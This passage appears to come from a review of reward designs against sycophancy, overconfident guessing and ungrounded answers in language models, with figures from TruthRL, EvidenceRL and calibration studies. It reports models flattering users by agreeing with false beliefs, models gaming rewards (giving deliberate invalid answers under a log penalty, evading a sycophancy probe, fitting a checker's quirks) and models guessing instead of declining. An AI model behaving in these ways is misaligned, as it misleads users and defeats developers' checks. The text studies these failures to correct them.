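λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(w₁ / w₀))

As before, A is 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. The terms w₁ and w₀ are the averages of exp(β × reward) over the reference model's agreeing and correcting answers, respectively. The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false.

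In the earlier example where raters preferred agreement 60–40, λ is 0.405. With this penalty, a model that agreed 30% of the time before training would still do so afterwards, instead of agreeing 39% of the time at β = 1 or 76% at β = 5. The right penalty can also depend on β, so a developer who changes the optimisation pressure would need to recalculate it. In the example where a few corrections were exceptionally good, λ is 0.83 at β = 1 but zero at β = 3, because strong optimisation already favours those corrections.

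Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction gives the model closest to the result of ordinary RLHF among all models that agree with the user no more often than the reference model does. It preserves the ranking among agreeing answers and the ranking among answers that correct the user. But it doesn't remove any sycophancy that the reference model already had. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so they propose a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average.

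Nobody has tested the calculated penalty in a full training run. To use it, a developer would need a program that recognises agreement, including when an answer agrees by leaving something out. The developer would also need to know which beliefs are false, because penalising agreement with true ones would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested a simpler penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's activations, then subtracted a constant multiple of the probe's score from the reward. They set the constant so that the penalty typically varied three-quarters as much as the reward.

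In the main test, a language model commented on 300 poems, with the user claiming to like the poem, claiming to dislike it, or giving no opinion. Papadatos and Freedman measured how much more often praise increased when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. As they selected the best answer from larger sets, of up to 32 answers, this gap widened with the original reward and narrowed with the corrected one. The experiment is about flattery more than factual accuracy, since there is no answer key for the quality of a poem.

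Choosing among 32 answers also leaves the language model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning can change it until it produces text that escapes the penalty. Carneiro's small student project at Stanford, *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, added a probe for sycophancy to the reinforcement learning reward. The probe's reading fell more than one standard deviation below its starting level, but an AI judge found no significant change in how much the model deferred to users. Carneiro stresses that this was one model on one task, but the result is still a reason not to use the same probe both to train a model and to check whether the training worked.

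### Asking for feedback after the outcome

A penalty requires a list of false beliefs, but sometimes a falsehood becomes clear from later events without one. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a method named by Liang and colleagues, evaluators see what would probably happen next before they give feedback. In the simulated shop, the customer rated the assistant only after learning whether the product had the required feature.

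An invented example shows why the timing matters. Suppose an assistant is honest 60% of the time, and only 30% of customers prefer the honest answer when they can't tell that the other one is false. Training at β = 3 reduces honesty to 11%. Now suppose customers judge the answers after seeing the outcome, which reveals the falsehood to 80% of them. Those customers all prefer the honest answer, and the rest choose as before. In total, 86% now prefer the honest answer, and the same training raises honesty above 99%.

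Liang and colleagues report that hindsight feedback left users better off than immediate feedback in three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, while satisfaction stayed high. But they acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when an answer has a long chain of consequences.

The simulation also has to predict the consequences correctly. In the shop example, the product table determined whether the customer would be disappointed. A language model would need accurate information about whether a herbal remedy works to simulate its effects, and that may be what the user asked. Many false answers also have no noticeable consequences. Someone who leaves a conversation believing the Great Wall myth may never find out that it is wrong.

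### Making "I don't know" better than a wrong answer

For questions with known answers, a developer can compute the reward without asking anyone's opinion. The simplest version gives one reward for a right answer and a lower one for everything else, including "I don't know". Like most popular benchmarks, it therefore encourages guessing. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) calls this side effect the "hallucination tax".

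In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a right-or-wrong reward on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. (This Wei is not the first author of the Google DeepMind study on checking long answers.) Without access to search results, the model's right answers rose from 40.1% to 42.8%, but its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 57.2%, and it no longer declined any questions. That is nearly five extra wrong answers for each extra right one. Training with verifiable rewards doesn't always make a model decline less, since OLMo 3 refused slightly more biography requests after that stage than before it.

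TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If a group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know", a reward that only separates right answers from everything else scores them all the same, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-way reward, declining scores above the group's average when wrong answers outnumber right ones, and below it when they are fewer.

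The reward for declining therefore sets how sure a model should be before it answers. If declining earns a reward of a and the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) on average. Answering earns more than declining when p is greater than (1 + a) / 2. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, this time with search results given to the model.

| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
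|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1, the same as a wrong answer | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for declining a question from −0.5 to 0 leads to 7.5 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and about one fewer right answer. Raising it again to +0.5 removes 3.6 more wrong answers but also six right ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, but their main score also counts a declined question as zero, which favours that choice. They also try counting a declined question as half a right answer. By that measure, the model trained with +0.5 would score about 52, against 49 for the one trained with 0.

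Most of the improvement comes from declining questions the model would otherwise get wrong. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL declined 84.5% of the time, while some of the other trained models gave wrong answers to nearly all of them. Without search results, the three-way reward cut wrong answers on CRAG from 44.5% to 16.3%, but right answers fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%.

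### Rewarding accurate confidence

A three-way reward fixes one threshold for everyone, although a doctor and a quiz contestant would want different ones. A model that gives an answer and an accurate level of confidence lets each reader decide. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward for this:

reward = C − (q − C)²

C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. At full confidence, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. At 50% confidence, a right answer scores 0.75 and a wrong one scores −0.25.

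If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p. With a 70% chance, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.40. With a 30% chance, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while claiming certainty loses 0.40. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer it considers most likely.

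A logarithmic penalty also encourages accurate confidence, but it can reward deliberate errors. A model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.31 on average if it reported its confidence honestly, but nothing if it gave a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Deliberate errors would score better whenever the chance of being right was below about 65%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the squared penalty avoids this problem because it is bounded.

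Damani and colleagues showed the problem in a toy task where the model could rarely be sure of the answer. With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, which resulted in perfect calibration and zero accuracy. With the squared penalty, it reached 34.4% accuracy with a calibration error of only 2 points.

This reward also depends on an accurate answer key. Suppose raters decide whether an answer is right and notice only 20% of errors. An answer with a 30% chance of being right then has an 86% chance of passing, so the model gets the most reward by stating 86% confidence. That number would match the chance of approval but greatly overstate the chance that the answer is right. The reward applies only to the stated number, so a developer would still have to check whether the model's ordinary wording conveys the same confidence.

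### Rewarding support from evidence

None of these rewards based on known answers depends on whether a model has grounds for what it says, so DeVilling's complaint about lucky guesses would still apply to a model that had learned when to decline. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the model for agreeing with the evidence it is given as well as for being right.

Another model compares the reasoning in each answer with each piece of evidence, such as a patient's scan report or a legal passage. It estimates the probability that the evidence supports the reasoning and subtracts the probability that the evidence contradicts it. The result furthest from zero, whether positive or negative, becomes the grounding score. The total reward includes up to 1 point for the required format, up to 1 for correctness and up to 2 for grounding.

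On heart diagnoses, Llama-3.2-3B's score for matching the patient's record rose from 37.0 to 54.5 out of 100, and the share of its diagnoses that were both correct and well supported rose from 32% to 62%. On legal questions, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers that had clear support rose from 33% to 68%, but its accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%, well within the margin of error for such a small test. The gains also varied by model, and Gemma-3-4B's diagnosis score improved by less than three points.

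When Tamo and colleagues removed the grounding reward and kept the others, Llama-3.2-3B's diagnosis score rose three points to 57.5, but its reasoning had much weaker support.

A model can learn to exploit any automatic check. To test for this, Tamo and colleagues measured grounding again with a checking model that had not been used in training. All five trained models still improved, but by less, with the share of correct and supported answers rising by 1 to 16 percentage points. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to the second checking model's lack of medical training, though some of the original improvement could also have come from fitting the first checking model's quirks.

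A more serious risk is that the evidence itself is wrong. Suppose a search returns a passage that repeats the Great Wall myth. A "yes" answer that follows the passage could earn 1 point for format and 2 for grounding, while a "no" answer that contradicts it could earn 1 for format and 1 for correctness. The false answer would score higher, 3 to 2, even though the developer had the right answer on file. Tamo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't verify the evidence, so someone still has to choose good sources.

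### Questions with no check

There is some evidence that training on questions with known answers may also make a model more truthful elsewhere. Wei and colleagues trained their models only on CRAG, but wrong answers also fell on three other sets of factual questions. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, while its right answers rose slightly. But all these tests have short answers that a program can mark, so we can't tell from them whether the model would be more truthful in an open conversation about someone's health or marriage.

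Developers still rely most on preferences for those conversations. Several of the 2026 pipelines use verifiable rewards first and finish with a round of RLHF for chat, which could bring back some of the faults the earlier stage reduced. Tian and colleagues leave open how best to combine ordinary preference rewards with factual rankings. Developers could measure wrong answers, refusals and sycophancy again after the RLHF round.

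Other questions, such as how heavily a government should tax inheritance, have no agreed answer. Sources can show how much a tax raised last year but not whether it was fair. Even choosing sources requires judgement. Nakano and colleagues had to decide how raters should assess a website's trustworthiness, and did not expect everyone to agree with their decisions.

| Failure | Correction | What the developer needs | How it can still fail |
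|---|---|---|---|
| Raters miss false claims | Show raters quotations from sources | A search tool, and raters with time to read | The source is wrong, or the model quotes only one side |
| Judges reward detail, so false claims multiply | Rank the model's own answers by a fact check | Reliable reference texts and a good checking program | The subject has no reference text, or the program makes mistakes |
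| Raters or users favour agreement | Penalise agreement with false beliefs | A way to detect agreement, and knowledge of which beliefs are false | The model learns to fool the detector |
| Users approve an answer before they see its effects | Ask for feedback after the outcome | An outcome that people can see, or an accurate simulation | The falsehood has no visible effect |
| The model guesses when it should decline | Score declining between right and wrong answers | Questions with known answers | The threshold doesn't suit every user |
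| The model claims too much confidence | Penalise the squared gap between confidence and correctness | Questions with known answers | The model's ordinary wording doesn't match its stated number |
| The model is right without good grounds | Reward agreement with the evidence | Trustworthy evidence | The model faithfully repeats bad evidence |
| The model settles disputed questions as its raters would | None of these methods | – | There is no answer key |
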